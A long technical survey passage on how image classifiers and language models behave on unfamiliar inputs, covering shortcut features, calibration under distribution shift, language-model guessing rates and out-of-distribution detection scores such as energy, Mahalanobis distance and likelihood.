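Real datasets contain cues of the same kind. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital system an X-ray came from, for example by a metal token visible in the scan. It combined this with each hospital's rate of pneumonia to make fairly good predictions, but did poorly on scans from new hospitals. A network might also label an empty green hillside "a herd of grazing sheep". Trained policies can follow wrong cues too.

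*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) describes a commercial image-labelling service that gave "cow" a score of 0.99 for a cow in an Alpine pasture. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" at 0.98 and "beach" at 0.97, but not "cow". The water and beach labels were correct, so this is an example of a missed animal rather than a confident false answer. The absence of grass may have made the cow harder to detect, just as a green hillside can lead a network to detect sheep that are not there.

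Beery and colleagues then used camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically, to measure the effect of location. They trained a classifier on images from ten sites in the American Southwest and tested it on images from other days at those sites and from nine new sites. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar sites and 41.04% at the new ones, although the species were the same and about equally common. Cropping the images to the animal lowered the rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at the new sites was still more than double the rate at the familiar ones. The wider background therefore can't be the only cause, and lighting or camera angle may also matter. The study did not measure confidence. Researchers still use the images to test recognition in new regions, most recently in *WildIng* (2026).

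### Which features a network happens to learn

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a network might rely on an unintended feature. Sometimes the feature is the best predictor in the training data. For example, doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, and their suspicion may rest on information that the photograph doesn't contain. The most accurate network on such data has to use the ink. In other cases, called underspecification, the intended features would work equally well, and the training data do not favour either.

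The difference matters when someone retrains the network. If the data force the network to use the ink, every copy should have the same weakness. If the task is underspecified, copies that differ only in the random seed can learn different shortcuts. This may be why the 50 ImageNet copies had almost the same scores on ordinary photographs but more varied scores on pixelated ones.

Nguyen and colleagues evolved patterned images to raise one ImageNet network's confidence, then tested them on another network that differed only in its random starting weights. The two networks gave the same label to 64.4% of the images, but both gave that label more than 99% confidence for only 6.1%. Part of the drop is probably due to images that had not reached 99% on the first network either. Even so, the two networks seem to have learned many of the same features but differed in which combinations of them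 produced near-certainty.

### Resemblance in features, not in pixels

Static and patterned fooling images both look nothing like photographs, but AlexNet's median confidence was about four times as high for the patterned ones. An adversarial digit may differ only slightly from a real digit at each pixel but have stronger features. An input's pixel distance from the training examples is therefore a poor guide to a network's confidence. A better guide is how strongly the input produces the features that separated the training classes and how familiar their combination is.

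A small semantic shift can therefore be more dangerous than a large one. A wolf has most of the features that distinguish dogs from cats, so a cat-and-dog classifier may well be more confident about a wolf than about an aeroplane. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which a network confidently mistakes new classes for similar known ones.

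Pearce and colleagues estimated how much such resemblance contributes to failures. They trained a ResNet-18 classifier on each of five datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. When confidence failed to separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones but a better analysis of the final-layer features could, they attributed the failure to softmax extrapolation. They attributed the remaining failures to overlap, where familiar and unfamiliar images have nearly the same final-layer features. The table gives the shortfall from a perfect AUROC, in percentage points.

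| Training data | Shortfall from extrapolation | Shortfall from overlap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 4.2 | 7.4 |

Overlap was the larger cause on average, but only because of the three sets of colour photographs; extrapolation mattered more for the two greyscale sets. These estimates are rough, because the extrapolation column includes familiar images that deserved low confidence because their classes were hard to tell apart, and the overlap column includes any error in the analysis of the features. Networks that Pearce and colleagues had first trained on ImageNet showed almost no overlap, but they had a different architecture and were tested on other, perhaps easier, datasets.

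In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) measured how much the pattern of strongly contributing connections between units differed from class to class in three ImageNet classifiers. On ordinary photographs, the average difference was 0.365 in Inception-v3, 0.227 in ResNet-50 and 0.121 in a vision transformer. On pictures of the same kinds of object in other styles, it fell to 0.064, 0.078 and 0.034 respectively. This fits the finding that a network's outputs become more alike as inputs become less familiar.

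The study also found that more connections in Inception-v3 counted as strong on the unfamiliar pictures. This can happen even if the signal fades, because the test compares each connection's contribution with the sum of all contributions to the same unit. If the contributions largely cancel out, the sum is small and more connections count as strong, even though the unit passes on little signal. The study measured neither confidence nor the distance to the optimal constant solution, so it is only indirect evidence about the mechanism.

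Rocha and colleagues suggest that a network's architecture determines whether it continues its last linear trend or falls back on a constant when an input is unlike its training data. Architecture clearly matters when input values have no upper limit. It can't fully explain the behaviour on images, though, because Kang and colleagues saw both kinds of behaviour in digit classifiers trained with the same loss. Rotating the images moved the predictions towards the constant, and an adversarial attack moved them away from it.

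### The default answers of language models

Language models also have default answers for unfamiliar inputs, which they learn during finetuning. Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text, then finetune it by training it further on a smaller set of questions and answers. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) call a question unfamiliar if it requires knowledge the model did not gain in the first stage.

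Finetuning on an unfamiliar question cannot easily teach the model the link between question and answer, but the model can still lower its loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions are generally like. The best such guess has the same form as the optimal constant solution, except that the average covers only the unfamiliar finetuning examples.

To test this, Kang and colleagues finetuned copies of Llama 2 7B, a fairly small model from 2023, on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. For one copy, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. For another, the answers to the unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As the test questions became less familiar, the first copy's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, and the second's approached 50% each for B and C.

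When a model spreads its probability evenly over four multiple-choice letters, a reader can see that it does not know the answer. In ordinary text, a guess has to be a particular name or date, which a reader will take as fact. One experiment finetuned three copies of a model on trivia questions, some of them unfamiliar. The copy finetuned on true answers to the unfamiliar questions gave plausible falsehoods more often as test questions became less familiar. The copy finetuned to answer the unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" gave that answer more often instead. The third copy was finetuned on equally many "I don't know" answers, but scattered over familiar and unfamiliar questions alike, and how often it gave that answer did not depend on how unfamiliar the question was.

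Rewards can also determine a model's default response to unfamiliar inputs. In another experiment, a correct multiple-choice answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options scored 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average. When declining to answer also lost 3 points, guessing was the better choice, and the model guessed at random more often as questions became less familiar. When declining lost no points, the model instead declined more often as questions became less familiar.

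## Measured accuracy and confidence when the inputs change

In experiments from 2018 and 2019, the accuracy of image classifiers on unfamiliar inputs fell much further than their confidence. Some newer classifiers do better on similar tests, partly because they start out less confident than their accuracy would justify. The improvement has not carried over to the medical and satellite images researchers have tried.

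### Unseen ages, breeds and species

Li and Hoiem measured accuracy and confidence under covariate shift on the cat-and-dog task with unseen breeds and on three other tasks. A face classifier learned to label people aged 18 to 59 as male or female and was then tested on younger and older people. An animal classifier learned to sort animals into four groups (mammals, birds, fish, and reptiles and amphibians) using half of the ImageNet classes in each group, and was then tested on the other half. An object classifier learned 20 kinds of everyday object from one collection of photographs and was then tested on a similar collection that other people had gathered at another time. All the classifiers were ResNet-18 networks, which are small by current standards.

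The expected calibration error is an average, so it can hide a few very confident mistakes. Li and Hoiem therefore also measured the error rate among predictions with at least 99% confidence. For a calibrated classifier, this rate is below 1%. The first number in each table cell is for familiar images and the second is for unfamiliar ones.

| Task | Error rate | Expected calibration error | Error rate at 99% confidence |
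|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 2.8%, 14.7% | 0.013, 0.109 | 0.47%, 6.02% |
| Cats and dogs | 1.6%, 9.5% | 0.010, 0.078 | 0.39%, 5.25% |
| Animal groups | 10.4%, 29.1% | 0.048, 0.187 | 1.34%, 8.70% |

When a person's age was outside the training range, the face classifier's near-certain predictions were more than 12 times as likely to be wrong. About 94% of these predictions were still right, so most of what the classifier had learned still applied. The differences were smallest for the object classifier, whose error rate at 99% confidence rose from 0.22% to 0.55%. Li and Hoiem had expected this because both of its collections came from the photo-sharing site Flickr and were put together in similar ways.

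These figures can also be used to estimate roughly how much confidence fell. If a classifier is overconfident at every level of confidence, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, the face classifier's average confidence was about 98.6% on familiar ages and 96.2% on unseen ones, a fall of about 2 points, while its accuracy fell by about 12. By the same calculation, confidence on the animal groups fell by about 5 points, while accuracy fell by about 19. In both cases confidence fell, as expected from the drift towards a constant answer, but by much less than accuracy.

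Li and Hoiem then compared several remedies. The best overall was an ensemble, which averaged the predictions of ten separately trained networks, each corrected by temperature scaling. A Bayesian method, which averages several predictions made with different units randomly switched off, came second. Both need many predictions for each image. Among the methods that need only one, plain temperature scaling did best. Li and Hoiem also trained a single network to imitate the ensemble, hoping to keep its benefits with less computation per image, but this did not consistently beat temperature scaling.

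On unseen ages, temperature scaling reduced the error rate at 99% confidence from 6.0% to 2.3%, and the ensemble reduced it to 1.0%. For the animal groups, the rate fell from 8.7% to 2.6% with temperature scaling and 1.3% with the ensemble. The overall calibration error improved less. On unseen ages, the ensemble's calibration error was still 0.077, nearly six times that of a single uncorrected network on familiar ages, and it mislabelled as many faces as before.

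The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. On faces of unseen ages, a network trained to imitate the ensemble, partly on extra unlabelled faces, was wrong in 0.12% of its near-certain predictions, the lowest rate of any method. But its overall error rate on those ages was slightly higher than the uncorrected network's.

Temperature scaling helped on unfamiliar images even though the temperature was fitted on familiar ones. A higher temperature would have reduced the loss on unfamiliar images further, with little harm to results on familiar ones. Li and Hoiem also tried raising the temperature for images that a separate detector scored as strange. This should have helped, but the fitting procedure usually gave the strangeness score no weight, probably because the held-out images included too few strange ones.

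When Li and Hoiem made an exception to their own rule and included unfamiliar faces in the fitting data, the adjustable temperature did better than any other method fitted on the same mixture, with an average loss of 0.297, compared with 0.313 for the ensemble and 0.328 for a fixed temperature. They suggest that developers collect a small extra set of examples from a different source for fitting. That seems sensible, but it helps only if the new source differs from the training data in roughly the way later inputs will.

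### Blur, snow and other corruptions

How far an unseen breed is from the familiar ones is hard to say, but researchers can increase the shift in steps by corrupting images. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet test photographs with added corruptions, such as fog, motion blur and pixelation, each at five levels of severity.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) applied 16 such corruptions, each at five levels, to the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets. They tested a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet and a 20-layer one trained on CIFAR-10. For each network, they compared ordinary softmax confidence with temperature scaling, ensembles of ten networks, randomly switching off units, and Bayesian methods that learn a range of plausible values for the weights.

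Accuracy and calibration worsened with every method as the corruption increased. Calibration errors were all fairly low and similar under mild corruption, but ensembles had the lowest calibration errors and the highest accuracy under stronger corruption. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks in the ensemble. Ovadia and colleagues also trained single networks with twice as many filters (the pattern detectors in each layer) to check whether ensembles do better simply because they are larger. These networks were no more accurate or better calibrated than the smaller ones under medium and strong corruption.

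Temperature scaling had a low calibration error under mild corruption, but the error rose considerably under heavier corruption, as one would expect when the temperature is fitted to clean images. Temperature scaling was still better than no correction, though ensembles and dropout tended to do even better.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers rotated handwritten digits or moved them sideways by increasing amounts. A Bayesian method had the worst accuracy on ordinary digits, so a developer who tested only on those would probably have rejected it. But when the changes were large, it had a much better Brier score than the other methods. This score averages the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answers. The Bayesian method was also less confident in general, and it was wrong less often when its confidence was high.

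The method that worked best on corrupted images was sometimes more confident than another method on images from none of the known classes. Among the CIFAR-10 networks, the one with temperature scaling spread its probabilities most evenly over the ten classes when shown photographs of house numbers, although it had been worse calibrated than the ensemble under strong corruption. In the digit experiment, most methods gave high confidence to images that were not digits.

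Ovadia and colleagues also point out that a network can have a low expected calibration error and still be useless. Suppose a test set has ten equally common classes and a network gives every class a probability of 0.1 for every image. Its confidence is always 10%, and about 10% of its answers are right, so its calibration error is close to zero. A calibration error that stays low under shift is therefore a good sign only if the network is also accurate enough to be useful.

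### Newer classifiers that start out underconfident

The networks in those experiments are now old. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three established designs (ResNet-50, a vision transformer and a Swin transformer) with three later ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). The later designs are also several years old, but they come from a period when developers had begun to use much heavier pretraining and stronger measures against overfitting.

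On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the later networks were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with a calibration error of 0.094, while the vision transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an error of 0.038. Minderer and colleagues, by contrast, had earlier found that accuracy and calibration improved together. The later networks were also underconfident, the opposite of the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues had made well known. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every level, its average confidence was about 77%.

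Hekler and colleagues tested the same six networks on shifted images, using 19 kinds of corruption from ImageNet-C and two sets of unaltered photographs, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 photographs collected later by the same procedure as the original ImageNet. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs selected because ResNet-50 networks misclassified them.

On ImageNet-V2, calibration error fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the later networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. On ImageNet-C, more severe corruption raised the older networks' calibration error and lowered the later networks' error, although all of them became less accurate. On ImageNet-A, the older networks became much worse calibrated, while the later ones changed little and ConvNeXt improved slightly. The ImageNet-A photographs were selected to fool ResNet-50, which partly explains that network's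 result. ImageNet-V2 is better evidence because it shows the same contrast without this selection.

Initial underconfidence can offset the effect of a shift on calibration because accuracy usually falls further than confidence. For example, a later network might have an accuracy of 86% and an average confidence of 77%, and an older one an accuracy of 80% and an average confidence of 84%. If a shift lowers the accuracy of both by 10 points and their confidence by 5, the later network ends up with 76% accuracy and 72% confidence, so the gap between the two shrinks from 9 points to 4. The older network ends up with 70% accuracy and 79% confidence, so its gap grows from 4 points to 9.

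On this account, the improvement comes partly from two errors that happen to cancel. A shift of a different size would leave the later network underconfident or make it overconfident. But Hekler and colleagues found that shifts raised confidence relative to accuracy much less in the later networks than in the older ones, and ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe shifts. So some of the improvement seems to be real robustness.

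Temperature scaling removes the initial underconfidence and the protection it provided. For an underconfident network, the fitted temperature is below 1, which raises the confidence of every prediction. In the example, scaling would raise the later network's average confidence on familiar images from 77% to 86%, matching its accuracy. If a severe shift then lowered accuracy by 18 points and confidence by 9, both would be 68% without scaling, but with scaling the network would have 77% confidence and only 68% accuracy.

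At the fourth level of corruption, temperature scaling made EVA's calibration error 0.018 higher than it was without correction, and at the fifth level 0.034 higher. Three correction methods more elaborate than temperature scaling also increased the error at both levels. Even on ImageNet-V2, a fairly mild shift, correction made EVA's calibration worse on balance.

Temperature scaling had mixed effects on the other networks. It reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error on familiar images from 0.094 to 0.016 and helped greatly on ImageNet-V2, but it worsened calibration on ImageNet-A. It helped ResNet-50 and the vision transformer on both shifted sets, as expected given their overconfidence there, though less on ImageNet-A. It hardly changed the Swin transformer's calibration on any set. Even after correction, the later networks had lower calibration errors under severe shift than the older ones,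 so the harm to EVA is not a reason to return to older designs.

Hekler and colleagues did not establish why the later networks start out underconfident. The networks' design, pretraining data and training procedure all changed at about the same time. The amount of pretraining data cannot fully explain the underconfidence, because the vision transformer in the older group was pretrained on the same large version of ImageNet as the later networks. Common training techniques, such as mixing or distorting images and softening the target probabilities, are plausible causes because they discourage extreme confidence. Separating the causes would require training many large networks that differ in one respect at a time.

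### Large networks adapted to smaller tasks

Few hospitals could train such a network from scratch, so they usually finetune one pretrained on ordinary photographs. Hekler and colleagues did this with ResNet, the vision transformer, ConvNeXt and BEiT for four medical tasks. The datasets ranged from 780 breast ultrasound images to 109,309 retinal scans, with chest X-rays and skin lesion photographs in between.

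The division between older and later networks disappeared. On all four tasks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, both convolutional networks, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers. Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks' reliance on small local patterns suits standardized clinical images, where the signs of disease may be subtle. The correction methods worked about as well on skin lesions as on ordinary photographs, but less well on the other three collections.

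The researchers then applied 15 kinds of corruption to the skin images, including some that a clinic might produce, such as black corners and written characters. This time every network's calibration error rose along with its error rate. ConvNeXt still had the lowest calibration error of the four, well below ResNet's, so the newer design kept some advantage. But its calibration no longer improved as the images got worse. Hekler and colleagues conclude that the earlier pattern came from how the networks were trained, especially the pretraining on huge numbers of similar images, and not from the design itself.

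Prompt tuning, a different kind of adaptation, can make a single network underconfident on some inputs and overconfident on others. CLIP is a model that classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog". Prompt tuning keeps CLIP's weights fixed and replaces part of the text with numbers learned from a few examples. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026) tuned the prompts on 16 images per class, then tested the model on the same classes and on classes not used in tuning. The model was underconfident on the classes used in tuning and overconfident on the others.

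The correct labels were available for the new classes too, since CLIP needs only their names. The problem was the gap between the two highest scores, which was too small for the tuned classes and too large for the new ones. One fixed temperature cannot correct both, because the tuned classes need a value below 1 and the new ones need a value above 1. Sharifdeen and colleagues regard CLIP as naturally well calibrated before tuning, so the tuning itself seems to have caused the miscalibration here.

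Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that networks pretrained on satellite images were poorly calibrated when clouds obscured a satellite image, so pretraining on similar images did not protect calibration. Of the 16 networks they compared, eight had been pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven had been pretrained on ordinary photographs, and one used random filters. They kept each network's weights fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its output features.

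On clean images, the satellite and photograph groups were equally accurate and equally well calibrated. In two collections where every network received the same colour images, the average calibration error was 0.023 for the satellite group and 0.024 for the photograph group. Under simulated cloud at the third level of severity, it rose to 0.44 for the satellite group and 0.25 for the photograph group. Both groups were then poorly calibrated, but the satellite group was clearly more overconfident, as it was at every level of severity and for all three families of corruption in the study.

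Lehmann and colleagues examined the networks' features to find the reason. Cloud and other corruption changed the features of the satellite networks less than those of the photograph networks, yet the features lost just as much of the information needed for the task. The simple classifier therefore received features much like familiar ones, and its confidence stayed high. This resembles the overlap that Pearce and colleagues described in the final layer of ordinary image classifiers. Developers often want features that stay stable under corruption, but this stability helps only if the features also keep the information needed for the task.

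Temperature scaling and ensembles could not make up for the damage. A Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples, roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. At the highest level of cloud, average accuracy was 15%, yet a rule that rejected low-confidence predictions would have accepted almost every prediction.

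The satellite experiments differed from the ImageNet experiments. Hekler and colleagues adjusted all the weights of their medical networks, while Lehmann and colleagues adjusted none, and cloud can hide what an image is supposed to show. Still, the two sets of results are compatible, because the satellite classifiers had a calibration error of only about 0.02 on clean images and so had almost no underconfidence to offset the effect of a shift. The satellite results do count against the broader idea that pretraining on similar images is enough to keep confidence reliable.

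### When a language model does not know the answer

For language models, one of the few regular measurements of something similar is a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* covers business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A model may answer a question or decline to. The firm reports what it calls the hallucination rate, which is

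wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either answered wrongly or declined, so "guessing rate" is a fair name for it. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, 20 wrong, and declines the other 20, its rate is 50%.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives the rates for two new OpenAI models. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026) gives results for models from Anthropic and Google. Effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

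| Model | Developer | Effort | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | high | 4% |

These are all among the most capable models of late 2026, so ability alone can't explain the wide range. The rate also depends on the effort setting. Artificial Analysis measured 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

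A model with a high guessing rate can still give few wrong answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best accuracy on the test, 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the firm's description suggests, the model was wrong on about 12% of all questions, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right. A weaker model that answered 20% of the questions correctly and guessed on only a quarter of the rest would be wrong on 20% of all questions.

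The rates have changed quickly. When the test first appeared, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a rate of 59%, but Artificial Analysis (2026) had revised the test in October, removing public questions and ones that had become too easy and adding new ones, so the higher rate doesn't show that the newer version was worse.

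When a network is asked a question it cannot answer, or shown a photograph of an unseen breed or an aeroplane, training has not fixed the right output, but the network can produce a definite answer anyway. But a corrupted photograph looks different from the training photographs, whereas a question about an obscure court case may be worded just like thousands of questions in the training data. The missing fact may even have appeared once or twice in the training text without the model retaining it. Such a question is not out-of-distribution in any ordinary sense, and a detector based on unusual wording would probably miss it.

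The measurements also differ in which inputs they count. Every classifier in an ImageNet-C experiment receives the same corrupted images, but each language model's guessing rate is calculated only from the questions it did not answer correctly. A model that knows more has fewer such questions, and they may be harder. The closest equivalent for an image classifier would be the share of its mistakes that it made with high confidence.

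A guess also reveals little about the model's probabilities, since the model may have assigned the date it names barely more probability than several others. Whether a model answers or declines depends partly on what its training rewarded, as Kang, Wallace and colleagues showed by changing the penalty for declining. Most image classifiers cannot decline unless someone adds a confidence threshold.

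Experiments in which a language model states a numerical confidence are closer to the image experiments. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems to give a confidence before and after reasoning, then tested them on other subjects, so it is clear what shifted. The method improved calibration on general trivia and a set of difficult science questions, but did not make it perfect. The paper treats SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as a more extreme shift and discusses its results separately.

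## Detecting out-of-distribution inputs

One remedy for a network's unreliable confidence on unfamiliar inputs is to detect those inputs and withhold the network's answer. Detectors work fairly well on images that look very unlike the training data, but they miss many images of new classes that resemble the known ones. Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when out-of-distribution inputs are rare.

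### A score and a threshold

A detector computes a score s(x) for an input x and compares it with a threshold. If higher scores mean more familiar inputs, it accepts x when s(x) is above the threshold and raises an alarm otherwise. Engineers can set the threshold without any out-of-distribution examples by choosing the value that accepts a fixed share of held-out familiar inputs, usually 95%. The miss rate, which papers call FPR95, is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that the same threshold accepts. The AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds.

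Suppose 100,000 inputs arrive and 100 of them are out-of-distribution. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of familiar inputs raises 90 true alarms and 0.05 × 99,900 = 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. For half of its alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one in 1,100 familiar inputs. A second look at an X-ray takes a few minutes, but a robot that stops at every alarm may never finish its task.

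Neither the AUROC nor the miss rate shows this problem, because neither depends on how common out-of-distribution inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of alarms that are real, averaged over many thresholds. Their digit classifier misread 1.7% of its test digits, and low confidence separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.97 but an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.48.

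### Scores computed from the logits

The simplest score is the softmax confidence, s(x) = maxₖ pₖ. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and calls their score a baseline that is still hard to beat. The score works less well when the shift is small. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to label parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal*, and its confidence identified words from tweets with an AUROC of 0.80 but words from blogs with only 0.61. The network's average confidence on the blogs was 93%. Blogs are closer in style to newspapers than tweets are, so it may well have labelled most of those words correctly.

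Softmax confidence depends only on the gaps between logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that also uses their overall level:

s(x) = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

An input's energy is minus the log of the sum of its exponentiated logits, and familiar inputs should have low energy. If a photograph has logits of 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and rabbit, the exponentials sum to 64.7, so the energy is −log 64.7, or about −4.17. Subtracting ten from every logit raises the energy to 5.83 but leaves the confidence unchanged. The energy can therefore distinguish a picture with low logits for all three animals from one with higher logits. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a familiar photograph and a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

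Switching the detection score from confidence to energy lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's average miss rate on six sets of unfamiliar images from 51% to 33% at one threshold. The average AUROC, which covers all thresholds, rose only from 0.909 to 0.919. It fell on two of the sets, textures and house numbers, so the improvement did not hold at every threshold.

Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs, so that energy follows the density of the training data. This argument has a gap, because adding ten to all the logits for an image lowers its energy by ten without changing its loss. Training therefore does not directly fix the level of the energy. The difference in energy between familiar and unfamiliar inputs must come partly from how networks compute logits, for example from the weaker features that Kang and colleagues observed on unfamiliar images. Energy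 can also fail far from the training data. If the largest logit of a ReLU network grows as an input moves outward along a ray, the input's energy falls and it appears more and more familiar.

### Distances between features

Other scores use the features h(x) that the network computes just before its logits. The Mahalanobis score, which *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced for this purpose, is

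s(x) = −min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

where μ_c is the average feature vector of class c in the training data and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much features usually vary around their class averages in each direction. Suppose an input's features differ from the nearest class average by 3 in each of two independent directions, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. The distance is (3/1)² + (3/10)² = 9.09, and nearly all of it comes from the direction in which training images hardly vary. The full method also perturbs each input slightly and combines the distances from several layers.

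This score treats every class as a single cloud of points, and all the clouds as having the same shape. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) avoids that assumption. Its method first scales every feature vector to length 1 and then uses the distance to the k-th nearest training example:

s(x) = −‖u(x) − u₍ₖ₎‖, where u(x) = h(x) / ‖h(x)‖

and u₍ₖ₎ is the scaled feature vector of that example. The detector has to store the training features and search them for every new input, which makes it slower than the scores above. Neither distance can help if the network gives familiar and unfamiliar images the same features.

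### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model learns the distribution of its inputs, and some such models can calculate a probability density p(x) for any image x. The score s(x) = log p(x) seems to be the most direct test of how familiar an input is.

In practice, a generative model can assign higher density to unfamiliar inputs than to inputs like its training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and house numbers averaged 2.389, where fewer bits mean higher density. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image, or a factor of roughly 2³³⁰⁰ in density.

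Two other kinds of generative model made the same mistake, and averaging five Glow models hardly changed the result. Images of a single flat colour received the highest density, at 0.589 bits. The effect went only one way, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher density to CIFAR-10 images.

The explanation that Nalisnick and colleagues give is that the house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less around them. For a simplified version of Glow, they approximated the average difference in log density between the two sets as

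½ Tr[ H (Σ_new − Σ_train) ]

where H is the curvature of the log density at the shared average and the two Σ matrices hold the variances of the pixels. Log density falls away from its peak, so the curvature is negative. The house numbers have smaller variances, so the second factor is negative too, and the result is positive whatever weights the model has learned. Making images greyer, which also reduces their variance, raised their density as the formula predicts.

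An input can have a high density without being typical. If an image consisted of 3,072 independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the all-zero image would have the highest density. But the squares of the draws would add up to about 3,072, so sampled images would almost never be close to all zeros. A detector could test whether inputs are typical instead, but Li and colleagues point out that the result depends on which property it measures. For example, the all-zero image would be very unusual in its vector length but ordinary in its average value, because the draws also average about zero.

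They also show that a perfect density model of the familiar data need not be the best detector, because the chance that an input is out-of-distribution depends on its density under both distributions. In their example, familiar numbers follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and out-of-distribution numbers follow one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. The density of the familiar numbers is the same at −2 and 2, so using it as the detector gives an AUROC of only 0.86. Flagging larger numbers instead gives 0.92. That rule would fail badly if the out-of-distribution numbers were centred on −2, but the density model's AUROC would not change.

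Newer generative models still have this problem. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion transformer, a type of image generator, trained on ImageNet. Its loss detected iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals reasonably well but failed badly on close-up textures. When the researchers added noise to the textures, the model could often reconstruct them accurately, although it had never trained on them.

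### Atypical features and uncertain labels

Li and colleagues argue that a better scoring formula cannot fix detectors built on ordinary classifiers, because the scores don't measure whether an input came from a different distribution. Distance scores measure how atypical the input's features are, and scores computed from the logits measure how uncertain its label is.

A ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) classified 95% of new test images correctly. When it was given images of dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training did not push the network to learn features that separate cats from dogs, because it could separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks without them.

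One study estimated the best performance any feature-based detector could achieve by building an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and out-of-distribution images. A real detector would not have those out-of-distribution images for training. The study counted the oracle's shortfall from a perfect AUROC as irreducible error. The hardest test set was ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs of classes outside ImageNet's usual 1,000. On it, the oracle fell more than 5 percentage points short even with features from ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large vision transformer trained on internet-scale data. "Irreducible" is a little too strong, because a non-linear classifier might separate the same features better, and earlier layers may keep information that the last layer loses.

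Real detectors did considerably worse than the oracle, partly because most feature directions are irrelevant to the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. When Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions, its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But in a small vision transformer, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made it harder to detect textures and iNaturalist photographs. A developer would therefore have to know which unfamiliar inputs to expect before choosing the directions.

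Scores based on the logits failed in two ways that would be expected if they measure uncertainty about the label. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is correct and the network is unsure. When the familiar images included only these photographs, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident on pictures of striped textures as on familiar photographs, and detection was close to chance.

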